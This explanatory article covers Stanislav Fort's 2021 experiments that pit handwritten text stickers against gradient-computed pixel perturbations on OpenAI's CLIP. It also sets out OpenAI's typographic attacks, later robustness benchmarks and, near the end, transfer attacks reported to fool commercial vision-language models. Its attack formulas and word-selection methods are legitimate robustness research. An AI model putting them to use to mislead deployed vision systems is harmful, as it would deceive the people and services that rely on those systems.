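# Stanislav Fort's "Pixels still beat text": attacking OpenAI's CLIP with text stickers and pixel changes

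## CLIP and the first attacks on it, January to March 2021

In the March 2021 blog post *Pixels still beat text*, the machine-learning researcher Stanislav Fort compared two ways of fooling CLIP, an image-and-text model from OpenAI. The first is to paste a written class name onto a picture, so that CLIP labels a dog with a BIRD sticker as a bird. The second is to change the picture's pixel values by amounts that people can hardly see, in a direction computed from the model itself. Fort claims that the second attack overrides the first, so that a small computed change can make CLIP label the dog with the BIRD sticker as a frog, or as any other class, about as easily as if the sticker weren't there.

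Developers later built CLIP into search tools, image generators and language models that accept pictures. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) describes how this reuse lets an attacker compute an attack against CLIP and then use it against the systems that contain it.

### How CLIP labels a picture

Image classifiers at the time usually learned a fixed list of classes from pictures that people had labelled by hand. Labelling was expensive. ImageNet, one of the largest such collections, took more than 25,000 workers to annotate 14 million images, according to *CLIP: Connecting text and images*, OpenAI's January 2021 announcement of the model. CLIP (short for Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training) learned instead from pictures that already had text beside them on the internet. Alec Radford and colleagues gathered 400 million pairs of images and text for the model, which they describe in *Learning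 Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021).

CLIP consists of two neural networks. An image encoder turns a picture into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and a text encoder turns text into a vector of the same length. The model was trained to pick out which of 32,768 randomly sampled text snippets belonged to a given image. This training is called "contrastive" because it adjusted both encoders so that the vectors of matching pairs pointed in similar directions and those of mismatched pairs did not.

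A model with that skill can classify pictures without any training on the classes in question, and researchers call this zero-shot classification. Suppose someone wants to sort photos into dogs and cats. They write two captions, "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", and the text encoder turns each into a vector. The image encoder does the same for the photo. A program then computes the cosine similarity $s_c$ between the photo's vector and each caption's vector, that is, the cosine of the angle between them: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they stand at right angles. In the code that OpenAI released, OpenAI's *CLIP* repository, the program multiplies these similarities by 100 and passes them through the softmax function, which turns any list of scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

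$$p_c=\frac{e^{100\,s_c}}{\sum_k e^{100\,s_k}}$$

The caption with the largest $p_c$ supplies the label.

Suppose a picture's vector has a similarity of 0.25 with "cat", 0.22 with "dog" and 0.20 with "truck". Scaled by 100, the scores are 25, 22 and 20, which softmax turns into 94.7%, 4.7% and 0.6%. If the picture is altered so that its similarity with "dog" rises to 0.28 while the other two stay the same, "dog" gets about 95% and "cat" drops below 5%. The picture's vector has moved very little relative to "dog", since the angle between them has only shrunk from 77.3 degrees to 73.7. The probabilities change so much mainly because of the factor of 100, which was learned in training and which Radford and colleagues capped at that value. Without it, the original three similarities would give 34%, 33% and 33%. So a CLIP probability of 95% may depend on a gap of 0.03 between two cosines, and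 anyone who can shift a picture's vector slightly has a good chance of changing the answer.

The percentages also compare only the captions provided. If the only choices are "cat" and "dog", a photo of a banana still gets two percentages that add up to 100%. OpenAI saw a harmful example of this when it gave CLIP a list that mixed racial categories with words such as "criminal" and "animal". CLIP put about 32.3% of the pictures of people aged 20 or under into the offensive categories. Adding "child" to the list cut the figure to about 8.7%.

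CLIP worked well by the standards of early 2021. It matched the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet without using any of the 1.28 million labelled examples that ResNet-50 was trained on.

CLIP had also learned to read to some extent. Pictures on the web often contain words, on signs, packaging and book covers, and the text beside a picture presumably often repeats them, so reading helps with the matching task. OpenAI presented this as an exciting behaviour that ordinary ImageNet models do not have. The ability was uneven. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, CLIP got 88% right, while people get 99.75%. But its image vectors did encode the meaning of written words. When OpenAI rendered the sentences of a sentiment-analysis dataset as pictures, a simple classifier using those vectors did as well as a basic language model given the text itself.

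### Fort's pixel attack of January 2021

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a model misclassifies it, classically by a change that people hardly notice. By 2021, researchers had been producing them for ordinary classifiers for years. CLIP differed from those classifiers because it had no fixed list of classes and used labels in plain English. In *Adversarial examples for the OpenAI CLIP in its zero-shot classification regime*, posted on 12 January 2021, a week after CLIP's release, Fort tested whether it had the same weakness and whether an attack that worked for the label "dog" would still work if the label said "hound".

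Fort tested CLIP on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. With only the class names as captions and no further training, CLIP labelled 87.37% of the 10,000 test images correctly. It mislabelled the other 1,263 before any attack. Fort compared this accuracy with what he could get from a ResNet20, a small network trained for this dataset, in a version without one of its usual components.

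The attack starts with a choice of target class $t$, say "frog" for a picture of an airplane. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that CLIP gives to the target, so it is large when the picture looks nothing like a frog to the model and falls towards zero as the model becomes sure of a frog. Every operation between the pixels and the final probabilities is differentiable. A program can therefore compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture, which records, for each colour value of each pixel, how the loss would respond to a slight increase. It then moves all the pixels a small step against the gradient and repeats:

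$$L(x)=-\log p_t(x),\qquad x\;\leftarrow\;x-\eta\,\nabla_x L(x)$$

The step size $\eta$ was 0.1, which Fort says he picked at random. At this step size, CLIP's probability for the target class typically passed 90% in fewer than 100 steps.

Writing the softmax out shows where each step pushes. With the similarities $s_k$ from before,

$$-\nabla_x L=100\Big[(1-p_t)\,\nabla_x s_t-\sum_{k\neq t}p_k\,\nabla_x s_k\Big]$$

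so the picture moves to raise its similarity with the target and to lower its similarity with the rivals, each rival weighted by its current probability. In the example with the cat, and "dog" as the target, the first step raises the similarity with "dog" and lowers the similarity with "cat" with almost equal weight, about 0.95 each. "Truck", at 0.6%, hardly enters. As the target's probability approaches one, all the weights fade and the steps become tiny. The captions' vectors never change during any of this. The attacker only needs the image encoder's weights, to compute the gradients, and OpenAI had put those on the internet. An attack that requires such access is a white-box attack.

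The same method had worked on older classifiers. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) gives the textbook version, which maximises $\log P(\hat y\mid\hat x)$, the log probability of the target class $\hat y$ for the altered image $\hat x$, subject to $\lVert x-\hat x\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon$, so no colour value may change by more than $\varepsilon$. Fort's January post sets no such limit. He kept updating the image until CLIP's probability for the target was as high as he liked, and described the results as perceptually similar to the originals. The post doesn't give a success rate over the test set or measure how far the pixels moved. Its handful of pictures is enough to show that CLIP has adversarial examples, but not whether CLIP was easier or harder to fool than an ordinary classifier.

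The more original half of the post tests whether an attack still works when the labels are reworded. Fort built an attack against one list of class names, then gave CLIP the clean and altered pictures with a second list of near-synonyms, such as "kitty" for "cat" and "hound" for "dog". The attack still worked, and an airplane altered to be classified as a "frog" was classified as a "toad" on the second list. He then tried long descriptions in place of names. An airplane altered towards "deer" matched "animal that lives in the forest and has antlers", while the unaltered airplane still matched "vehicle that flies in the air". Attacks carried over to these descriptions much less often than to synonyms, though Fort gives no counts for either.

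Fort concluded that an altered picture actually looks like the broad concept to the model, and that the attack doesn't depend on one particular label. A more modest explanation is possible. CLIP's text encoder learned from captions, and it presumably places texts about frogs and texts about toads close together in its vector space. An attack that moves the picture's vector towards "frog" will then also move it towards "toad", whatever the new pixels look like. The attack's weaker effect with long descriptions fits this account too, if a sentence about forests and antlers lies further from the word "deer" than a synonym would. On this account, the attack carries over to other labels mostly because of how the text vectors are arranged. A modest form of Fort's conclusion still holds, because the altered picture has moved into the general neighbourhood of frogs and an opponent can't undo the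 attack by rewording the label.

### OpenAI's multimodal neurons and the attack with written words

Researchers at OpenAI found the second weakness. On 4 March 2021, Goh, Olah and colleagues published *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, a long investigation of the individual neurons in CLIP's image encoder. Each neuron is a unit of the network that outputs a single number for each picture, and the researchers looked for what made that number large. They compared their results with a 2005 finding by neuroscientists that single cells in the human brain responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, drawings of her and her written name.

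CLIP contains units of the same kind. One responds to photographs of people in Spider-Man costumes, comic-book drawings of the character, spiders, and an image of the word "spider". In the blog post accompanying the study, OpenAI describes a finance neuron that responds to both piggy banks and a string of dollar signs. Goh and colleagues show a comparable unit from an older image classifier that responds to photographed faces but not significantly to drawings or text.

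If a picture of a thing and a picture of its name activate the same neuron, then writing the name on something else should mislead the model. Radford had noticed early on that CLIP was learning to read, and he proposed such attacks as a line of research. Goh and colleagues call them typographic attacks, and they mislabelled several household items by hand to test them. In the best-known example, an apple had a piece of paper on it with the word "iPod". CLIP classified it as an iPod, and Gizmodo reported at the time that it did so with more confidence than it had shown for the plain apple.

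The researchers acknowledged that they couldn't tell from photographs of labelled fruit how often the trick works, so they built an automated version. A program wrote a short text onto each picture eight times, always in the same font and positions. They counted an attack as a success if the intended wrong class became CLIP's top answer. In one of their examples, CLIP labels a picture of a chihuahua "Chihuahua" at 17.5%, just ahead of several other small dogs. When the word "pizza" is written over the picture eight times, CLIP labels it "pizza" at 83.7%.

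They found texts that worked in two ways. For some they looked through the neurons for units with a strong response to particular words, which produced the attacks for piggy bank, waste container and Siamese cat. For others, such as rifle, pizza and shark, they searched through ImageNet's class names for short ones that were effective by themselves. They then measured success on 1,000 ImageNet images, leaving out of the count any image that CLIP had already put in the attack class:

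| Intended wrong class | Text written on the image | Share of pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| waste container | trash | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| great white shark | shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| Siamese cat | meow | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| piggy bank | three dollar signs | 6.99% | 36.4% |

Their most successful attacks reached 97% with about 7% of the pixels changed. Before any attack, the model classified 74.2% of the images correctly.

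Three of the four texts in the table share no word with the class they produce, such as "meow" for Siamese cat. The attack therefore seems to work through the meaning of the text, as the shared-neuron account predicts, and not by matching the spelling of the label. However, the success rates vary a lot, and two of the four attacks failed more often than they worked. The researchers also picked these texts because they looked promising, so the table doesn't show how well an arbitrary word would work.

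The set-up differed from Fort's in two ways that matter for comparing the results. Goh and colleagues list the rates in the table under "linear probes", which are simple classifiers trained on CLIP's image features with labelled ImageNet pictures, while Fort used zero-shot classification, which involves no such training. Chelsea Voss, who ran the typographic tests, confirmed the attacks under both methods. The OpenAI team also attacked a different version of CLIP, RN50x4, whose weights OpenAI released only with the March study, so Fort can't have used it in January.

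The researchers compared their method with a different attack from the one in Fort's post. Brown and colleagues had shown in 2017 that an attacker can compute a garish sticker, called an adversarial patch, that makes classifiers output a chosen class wherever the sticker lies in the scene. They optimized a patch of pixels by gradient steps over many photographs, placing it at random positions, sizes and angles so that it didn't depend on any one background. In their demonstration, a classifier labeled a photo of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. With the printed sticker beside the banana, it output "toaster" with 99% confidence. An ordinary picture of a toaster, pasted in as a control, was far less effective than the computed sticker.

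A written word, like a patch, completely changes a small part of the image and leaves the rest alone, whereas Fort's January attack could change every pixel slightly. Goh and colleagues judged their results competitive with those for the patch, though on a different model. They considered typographic attacks weaker than patches and similar physical attacks because they work only on models with multimodal neurons, which on this account excludes the classifiers that Brown and colleagues had fooled. But they also considered them stronger, because the attacker needs no gradients, weights or computer. Once people know that a model responds to writing, anyone with a pen can attack it, including six-year-olds, according to the researchers.

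## The March 2021 experiments: stickers and pixel changes on the same image

After OpenAI showed its apple with the "iPod" label, some people remarked that adversarial examples had become very easy to make, since a post-it note would do. Fort concluded that a labelled apple shouldn't count as a traditional adversarial example. He wanted to know which attack decides the label when a sticker pulls CLIP towards one class and a pixel perturbation on the same image pulls it towards another. His post is dated 5 March 2021, a day after OpenAI's study, and he added two more experiments on 15 March.

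OpenAI's researchers had put paper on physical objects, while Fort pasted his stickers onto images on a computer. He wrote the CIFAR-10 class names on paper by hand, cropped out each word and saved it as an image file so that he could lay the same sticker over any picture. He computed the pixel perturbations as he had in January, and again typically needed fewer than 100 steps.

Fort doesn't name the version of CLIP in the text of the post, and he gives neither the size and position of the stickers nor a number for the perturbation budget. The version can be guessed from his accuracy on CIFAR-10. According to OpenAI's *Model Card* for CLIP, the original release had two variants, one with a ResNet as its image encoder and one with a Vision Transformer, a network that cuts the picture into square patches and processes them together. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language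 Supervision* reports zero-shot accuracies on CIFAR-10 of 75.6% to 86.8% for the five ResNet versions, all below Fort's 87.37%. The smallest Vision Transformer, ViT-B/32, gets 91.3% with captions such as "a photo of a bird". Fort used bare class names, which probably lowered his accuracy by a few points, so he was almost certainly using ViT-B/32. Goh and colleagues had run their automated attacks on a ResNet version, so if the guess is right, Fort's stickers also showed that writing could mislead a CLIP model with a quite different image encoder.

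CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels wide, which leaves about three pixels per letter for the ten-letter word "automobile", too few for legible handwriting. CLIP's image encoder takes pictures 224 pixels wide, so Fort presumably enlarged each picture before pasting the sticker. If he also computed the perturbation on the enlarged picture, the attack could adjust 150,528 colour values instead of 3,072.

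### Stickers with the correct class name

Fort first pasted the correct class name onto each of the 10,000 test images, such as FROG on the images of frogs, and reran the zero-shot classification. Accuracy rose from 87.37% to 100%. Because he had done no further training, Fort took this as evidence that CLIP is really good at reading text in an image.

The 100% score measures reading much more than recognition, since a program that read only the ten words would get the same score. The 1,263 images that CLIP had mislabelled without stickers are more informative, because adding a sticker changed CLIP's answer on every one of them. But the object in the picture was also evidence for the class on the sticker. Goh and colleagues had used texts that contradicted the picture, and some of those failed more often than they worked. Fort gives no rate for misleading stickers, writing only that a sticker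 "typically" changes CLIP's decision. He also seems to have made one sticker per class, so CLIP had to read the same ten pieces of handwriting against different backgrounds.

Only two figures in the post cover the whole test set, the accuracy without stickers and the 100%. For the other results, the only evidence is pictures that Fort chose to show, usually two or three per experiment.

### A pixel perturbation towards a third class

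In the main experiment, Fort took an image that CLIP labelled correctly, pasted on a sticker naming a second class, and then changed the pixels of the combined picture to push CLIP's label towards a third. The post opens with an example, a dog with a BIRD sticker that CLIP labels a frog after the pixel changes.

Fort shows three such sequences. In each, the sticker changed the label to the text written on it, and the perturbation then changed the label to the third class. He notes that the images before and after the perturbation are very hard to tell apart without subtracting one from the other. The post's title refers to this result, in which the perturbation decided the label even though it was less visible than the sticker.

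He then tested whether a correct sticker would protect an image from pixel changes. In his examples, perturbations still changed CLIP's label, even though CLIP had made no mistakes on unperturbed images with correct stickers, which suggested that such images might be harder to attack. In one example, the sticker raised an already high probability for the correct class, but a perturbation changed the label very easily. In another, CLIP initially mislabelled a frog as a bird. The FROG sticker corrected the mistake, but a small perturbation then made CLIP label the picture an automobile with high confidence.

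The softmax formula helps to show why a more confident answer may give little protection. A probability of 95% can rest on a lead of only about 0.03 in cosine similarity. If a sticker raises the correct class to 99.9% and only one rival matters, the lead grows to

$$\frac{1}{100}\ln\frac{0.999}{0.001}\approx 0.069$$

The attack now has to close a wider gap, so it should need a somewhat larger change or a few more steps, but the gap is still small. High confidence also doesn't weaken the gradient at the start of the attack.

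Fort concluded that the attack was as easy with a sticker on the image as without one, and that this "shows how ubiquitous adversarial vulnerabilities are". The examples show that a correct sticker is not a reliable defence, but it might still make the attack harder. Fort doesn't compare the number of steps or the size of the change needed with and without the sticker. If the sticker raised the number of steps from 30 to 60, the attack would still look very easy.

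### Perturbing only part of the picture

These first experiments did not show how the pixel changes override the sticker. The changes might make the sticker unreadable to CLIP, or they might leave it readable and alter what CLIP detects in the rest of the image. After talking to Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, and Yihui Quek, Fort added a test of this on 15 March. He ran the attack three ways, allowing pixel changes everywhere, only outside the sticker, or only inside it.

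In Fort's main example, a DEER sticker turns a picture of a bird into what he calls a convincing deer. The pixel changes are meant to make CLIP answer "automobile" instead. When the attack changed every pixel, CLIP gave "automobile" 98%. When Fort kept the sticker as it was and let only the rest change, "automobile" still got 96%, so the attack could succeed without altering the handwritten word. If one other label had all the remaining probability, the drop from 98% to 96% would come from a change of only about 0.007 in the gap between the two labels' cosines.

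The attack was less effective when Fort kept the same budget but confined the changes to the sticker. The text of the post gives no percentage for "automobile" in this case. CLIP still gave "deer" a small probability, which Fort took as a sign that it could still read the word. He reports that in many other cases the sticker-only attack failed to change the label.

In one failure that he describes as quite typical, the picture again showed a bird with a sticker on it, and the perturbation inside the sticker was aimed at "ship". The probability of "ship" rose, but not enough to change the label. The probability of "bird", the real content of the picture, also rose, although the attack was not designed to raise it. Fort thinks the perturbation had partly damaged CLIP's ability to read the sticker, so the word had less influence and the bird underneath had more.

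From these cases he concluded that the sticker, and CLIP's ability to read it, are less easily upset by pixel changes than the rest of the picture is. He added that the sticker's limited area might be the reason. The effect of area is easy to work out for small changes. If $M$ is the set of colour values that the attack may alter and $\delta_i$ is the change to colour value $i$, the picture's similarity with the target class rises by roughly

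$$\Delta s_t\approx\sum_{i\in M}\frac{\partial s_t}{\partial x_i}\,\delta_i$$

If each colour value can change by at most $\varepsilon$, the attack does best by moving every allowed value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises $s_t$. To first order, this raises $s_t$ by $\varepsilon\sum_{i\in M}\lvert\partial s_t/\partial x_i\rvert$. If the sticker covered a tenth of the picture and CLIP were equally sensitive to every pixel, an attack inside the sticker would have a tenth of the effect of an attack on the whole picture, and an attack outside it would have nine tenths.

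A budget could also limit the overall size of the perturbation, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Restricting the attack to a small area then weakens it less, because it can make larger changes there. With the same sticker, the attack inside would get about 32% of the full effect and the attack outside about 95%. Fort doesn't specify which kind of budget he used. With either kind, an attack outside the sticker would be almost as strong as one on the whole picture and an attack inside it much weaker, as he found, even if the handwriting were no harder to attack than the rest of the picture. To tell whether the sticker's size or the handwriting's resistance explains the result, he would have needed to perturb an area of the same size elsewhere in the picture, and he reports no such test.

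### Moving a perturbed sticker to a new picture

The other addition of 15 March also came out of a conversation with Shah. Fort took the DEER sticker from the bird picture, with the perturbation towards "automobile" still in its pixels, and pasted it onto other, unaltered images from the CIFAR-10 training set. He wanted to see whether the written word or the perturbation would determine CLIP's classification.

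In both examples that Fort shows, CLIP labelled the picture by the object actually in it, although the probabilities of "deer" and "automobile" each rose slightly compared with the plain image. Fort concluded that the attack on the sticker was quite brittle, since changing the background was enough to make it ineffective, and that the text was "equally easy to disrupt".

It isn't surprising that the pixel pattern failed to carry over, because Fort had computed it from the gradient at one picture, the bird with its sticker. On another background the gradient is different, and changes that used to add up in favour of "automobile" may partly cancel out. Brown and colleagues had avoided this problem by fitting their toaster patch to many photographs. Fort's sticker may also have carried only part of the attack. He doesn't specify whether he took it from the run that changed the whole picture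 or the run that changed only the sticker. If he took it from the first, most of the perturbation was left out.

The weakness of the word is harder to explain. A clean DEER sticker had been enough to make CLIP classify the bird as a deer, but the perturbed sticker failed to do this on a new image. Fort had just concluded that CLIP's reading of the sticker was not very brittle, and this result seems to suggest the opposite. Both findings can hold if changes inside a sticker are good at weakening the word but bad at putting another class in its place. CLIP would then fall back on the real object, as it did in both transplants and had begun to do in the picture of the bird pushed towards "ship". However, that explanation rests on three pictures, and Fort doesn't report how a clean DEER sticker would have done on the two new images, which may just have been harder for any sticker to override.

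Shah summarised the post in his weekly Alignment Newsletter. He considered the simple explanation that pixel attacks work by spoiling CLIP's ability to read, but thought the results of these additional tests "don't seem to tell a clean story". He suggested the puzzle as a challenge for researchers who study how neural networks work internally.

### Alternating stickers and perturbations

In another experiment in the original post, Fort alternated the two attacks. He started with a picture that CLIP correctly labelled a cat. Adding a TRUCK sticker moved the label partly to "truck", with some probability left on "cat". Perturbing the pixels towards "dog" then made CLIP confidently label the picture a dog. He kept adding TRUCK stickers and perturbing the result towards "dog" in turn, and the label seemed to follow whichever step came last.

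However many TRUCK stickers the picture had on it, a new perturbation easily changed CLIP's label back to "dog", though Fort had hoped for more stability. He shows two such sequences and doesn't say how often the pattern held.

Shah describes a slightly different version of the test in the Alignment Newsletter. The sticker bears the true class name, a perturbation changes the label, and another copy of the same sticker restores the correct answer. The sequence Fort describes in words has no correct sticker, since the picture shows a cat and the two attacks push CLIP towards "truck" and "dog". Both accounts alternate between stickers and perturbations.

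It also means that the pixel attack doesn't win permanently. A new sticker beats a perturbation already in the picture, just as a new perturbation beats the stickers, and Fort's heading for the experiment is "Pixels beat text, beat pixels, beat text, ….". The new sticker may succeed both because it adds a clean, readable word and because it covers some of the perturbed pixels and changes the picture for which Fort had computed the rest. The transplanted stickers had already shown that a perturbation can work poorly when its surroundings change. Pasting a blank piece of paper over the dog would have shown how much of the reversal came from the word TRUCK, but Fort doesn't report trying this.

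## What the claim that pixels beat text means, and how far it holds

A correct text sticker made the task much easier for CLIP, so Fort thought one could also expect it to make CLIP more resistant to attack. He found no added resistance, and concluded from his examples that adversarial weaknesses are "ubiquitous in classifiers" and very hard to remove. Later measurements support this conclusion better than his post does. The title's claim is narrower than it looks, because in the main experiment the pixel attacker had the model's weights and also made the last change to the picture.

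### Whether a sticker counts as an adversarial example

Fort supports his view that a sticker isn't a traditional adversarial attack only by contrasting it with small pixel changes. Other researchers use the term "adversarial" more broadly. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models*, include typographic attacks among the adversarial attacks they tested. Brown and colleagues called their toaster patch adversarial even though it, like a sticker, was in plain sight.

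If the term covers cases where a model gives an answer that no sensible person would give, the apple with the "iPod" label qualifies, since people still see an apple. But that mistake is easier to understand than CLIP classifying the perturbed dog as a frog. The apple picture contains the word "iPod", and CLIP learned from captions, which might well mention it. Nobody would mention a frog in a caption for the dog picture. So the distinction seems worth keeping, though it doesn't show which attack is more dangerous.

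A visible attack can also be hard to filter out. *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* (Wang, Zhao and Larson, 2025) notes that about half the images in LAION-2B, a widely used collection of web images, contain text, so a filter that rejected every image with text would reject many harmless ones.

### Why perfect accuracy gave so little protection

The rise to 100% accuracy showed that CLIP could read the stickers, but not how close each picture was to a wrong label. That depends on how large the correct class's lead is and how quickly pixel changes can reduce it. For small changes, the budget needed to move CLIP from the correct class $y$ to another class $t$ is roughly

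$$\varepsilon^*\approx\frac{s_y-s_t}{\sum_i\left|\partial (s_y-s_t)/\partial x_i\right|}$$

A correct sticker probably increases the lead in the numerator. The sum in the denominator measures CLIP's sensitivity to the pixels, and there is no obvious reason why a sticker would reduce it much.

Wang and colleagues measured the smallest successful changes for pictures without stickers. For ViT-B/32, the version Fort almost certainly used, the median CIFAR-10 picture needed a change of about 0.002 per colour value on a scale from 0 to 1, or about half a brightness level on a scale from 0 to 255. A common perturbation budget, 8/255, is about sixteen times as large. By the formula, if CLIP's sensitivity stayed the same, a sticker would have to make the lead about sixteen times larger before an attack with that budget failed on the median picture. Raising CLIP's confidence from 95% to 99.9% makes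 the lead only 2.3 times larger.

This estimate is rough because the formula treats CLIP as linear, and because the benchmark's attacks could push an image into whichever wrong class was nearest, while Fort aimed at a particular one.

It was also reasonable to expect that an easier task would be harder to attack. Choosing among ten CIFAR-10 classes is easier than choosing among ImageNet's 1,000, and ViT-B/32 was harder to attack on CIFAR-10. With DeepFool, an attack that searches for the smallest change that works, the median change was 0.0020 on CIFAR-10 and 0.0008 on ImageNet, though the pictures differ as well as the number of classes. Wang, Zhao and Larson found a similar pattern for written words in an open-source version of CLIP, which was misled less often when it had been more confident in the right answer beforehand. An easier task probably gives some protection, but far too little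 against an attacker who can compute gradients.

### Who moves last, and with what knowledge

Fort computed each perturbation with the sticker already in the picture, so the program could measure how CLIP responded to that exact combination and adjust the perturbation at every step. He did not optimize the stickers, which he made without using any information about the model or the picture. The pixel attack therefore had the advantage of being both optimized and applied last.

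The experiment with alternating stickers and perturbations fits this reading. A TRUCK sticker added later changed the label from "dog", which should not have happened if pixel changes were stronger than text regardless of order.

An even comparison would require the pixel attacker to choose a perturbation before knowing which sticker would be used, perhaps by averaging gradients over many stickers, much as Brown and colleagues averaged over many backgrounds. It would also let the text attacker use the model to choose the word, its size and its position.

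Wang, Zhao and Larson tried part of the second idea. They matched each of 579 one-word ImageNet class names with one of 579 pictures. For each picture, they chose the unused word whose text vector was closest to the picture's, leaving out the correct label. This raised the success rate by 21% over random matching. The best words often named something that looked similar or was related in meaning, such as "ballplayer" for a picture of a baseball. Some choices had no obvious connection to the picture, such as "sidewinder", a kind of snake, for a pizza.

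The same choices also worked better than random ones on InstructBLIP, a language model that accepts pictures and uses an image encoder similar to CLIP's. When asked to choose between the true label and the written one, InstructBLIP was right 63% of the time before the attack and 39% after it. With randomly matched words, its accuracy fell only from 62% to 49%. Guessing would give 50%, so InstructBLIP was not very good at this task even before the attack. But the experiment shows that a text attacker can benefit from knowing a model, so Fort's fixed stickers were not the strongest text attack available. The method doesn't help an attacker who needs one particular wrong answer, because it picks whichever wrong answer is nearby.

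### Which attack is larger

Fort was also impressed that such a small change could override such an obvious one. How much smaller it is depends on the measure. A picture at CLIP's input size has 50,176 pixels with three colour values each, and the texts in OpenAI's automated test changed about 7% of the pixels. Suppose a sticker changes that share of the picture and moves each colour value by half its range. Its Euclidean size, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, is then

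$$0.5\sqrt{3\times 3{,}512}\approx 51$$

A perturbation that uses the full budget of 8/255 on every colour value has a size of

$$\frac{8}{255}\sqrt{3\times 50{,}176}\approx 12$$

| Measure | Sticker over 7% of the picture | Change of 8/255 everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels changed | about 3,500 | 50,176 |
| Largest change to one colour value | 0.5 | 0.03 |
| Sum of all changes | about 5,270 | about 4,720 |
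| Euclidean size | about 51 | about 12 |

The sticker changes about one-fourteenth as many pixels as the pixel attack, but its largest single change is sixteen times larger. The sums of all changes are nearly equal. The Euclidean measure squares each change before adding, so it gives more weight to a few large changes than to many small ones.

A white-box attack also usually needs much less than the full budget. At the median of 0.002 for CIFAR-10, a change to every colour value has a Euclidean size below 1 and a sum of about 300. This is much smaller than the sticker by every measure in the table except the number of pixels, which supports Fort's point about size, but only for an attacker with gradients.

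### The 2024 benchmark

Wang and colleagues ran both pixel and typographic attacks on the same CLIP models. Their benchmark, RoZ, includes pixel attacks with three kinds of access. In the first, the attacker has the model's weights. In the second, the attacker sees only the model's output probabilities and estimates the gradient by trying random changes. In the third, the attacker computes the attack on a different model, here an image classifier called ResNet-152, and hopes it transfers to CLIP. For the typographic attack, a program wrote the name of a random wrong class on each picture, eight times for ImageNet and four times for the smaller CIFAR-10 pictures.

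The results for ViT-B/32, with pixel changes limited to 8/255, were:

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Accuracy left on ImageNet | Accuracy left on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated gradient steps | CLIP's weights | 0% | 0% |
| A single gradient step | CLIP's weights | 10.2% | 26.8% |
| Estimated gradients | CLIP's output probabilities | about 41% | about 61% |
| Transfer from ResNet-152 | another model's weights | 61.0–62.8% | 83.9–88.3% |
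| Written class name | the class names | 45.1% | 17.1% |

Without any attack, this model gets 63.4% on ImageNet. Repeated gradient steps brought all six CLIP versions in the benchmark to 0% on ImageNet, and ordinary ImageNet classifiers to 2.1% or less. These results support the claim that the weakness is ubiquitous much better than Fort's examples do, at least among models without special training against it. One ordinary classifier kept about 91% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under repeated gradient steps, but DeepFool brought it to 0%, so the other attacks had probably malfunctioned.

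In this benchmark, pixel changes clearly beat text only when the attacker had CLIP's weights. Attacks transferred from other models had almost no effect on ImageNet, where the difference from 63.4% is within sampling error for 1,000 test pictures. Writing a word on the picture lowered CLIP's accuracy by 18 points and required no second model or computation. Attacks with estimated gradients did slightly better than text on ImageNet and much worse on CIFAR-10, though they ran for at most 20 iterations and might have done better with more.

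The text often failed to produce the intended answer. On ImageNet, ViT-B/32 gave the written class for 13.1% of the pictures, compared with 77.5% on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy on ImageNet fell by more than 13.1 points, so the text must sometimes have pushed it towards a class that was neither the correct one nor the written one. ViT-B/32 was also the least susceptible of the six versions of CLIP. RN50x4 gave the written class for 44.2% of the ImageNet pictures when the text was a random class name. OpenAI's researchers had attacked the same version with hand-picked texts, and their best attacks reached 97%.

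Some of the drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10 occurred because the words covered a good part of a small picture, whether or not the model read them. The same writing reduced an ordinary ViT-B/32 classifier's accuracy to 65.1%, from probably about 95%, although that classifier gave the written class only 3.7% of the time. The 77.5% success rate is therefore a better measure of CLIP's reading than the drop in accuracy.

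The comparison between the two attacks is also uneven. The pixel attacks were untargeted, while each text named a particular class. Untargeted attacks are easier, so this difference can't explain why the transferred pixel attacks did worse. On ImageNet, the pixel attacks also covered only 1,000 pictures, while the text attacks covered 50,000. More seriously for Fort's question, the benchmark never combines the two attacks on one picture, so it doesn't measure how often a perturbation overrides a sticker.

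### Stronger pixel attacks without the weights

Transferred attacks did poorly in 2024 largely because they were computed on ResNet-152. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) found that attacks computed on convolutional networks such as ResNets work poorly against Vision Transformers like ViT-B/32. They instead used up to 64 other CLIP encoders to compute a single perturbation that could be added to every picture. The largest set of encoders was mostly Vision Transformers. They then tested the perturbation on nine encoders they had not used, including OpenAI's ViT-B/32.

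With a budget of 12/255, this one pattern removed an average of 63.4% of the accuracy on ImageNet and 87.6% on CIFAR-10. When it was learned from only one encoder, it removed 31.2% on ImageNet. The written words in the 2024 benchmark removed 29% of ImageNet accuracy from ViT-B/32 and about 60% from the ResNet versions of CLIP. The budgets and most of the models differ, but text no longer has a clear advantage for an attacker without the weights.

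The attack also removes one objection to Fort's contest, because Huang and colleagues fixed the perturbation before seeing the test pictures, just as Fort had fixed his stickers. They published a collection of such perturbations that anyone can add to a picture, but they didn't test whether these override a sticker. Many of the perturbations contain building-like shapes mixed with meaningless marks that look like text. A strong pixel attack on CLIP may therefore partly exploit the same response to writing as a sticker does, though the study doesn't establish this.

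Targeted attacks have improved too. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, attacked commercial models using four open CLIP encoders, two of them versions of ViT-B/32. They changed each picture so that these encoders gave it a vector similar to another picture's, and averaged the gradients over ten random crops at each step. With a budget of 16/255, 60% of the attacks succeeded on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 97% on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. An older method using a single CLIP encoder never exceeded 3% on these models. At 8/255, the new attack succeeded 44% to 51% of the time on the GPT-6 models, and at 4/255, at most 20% of the time.

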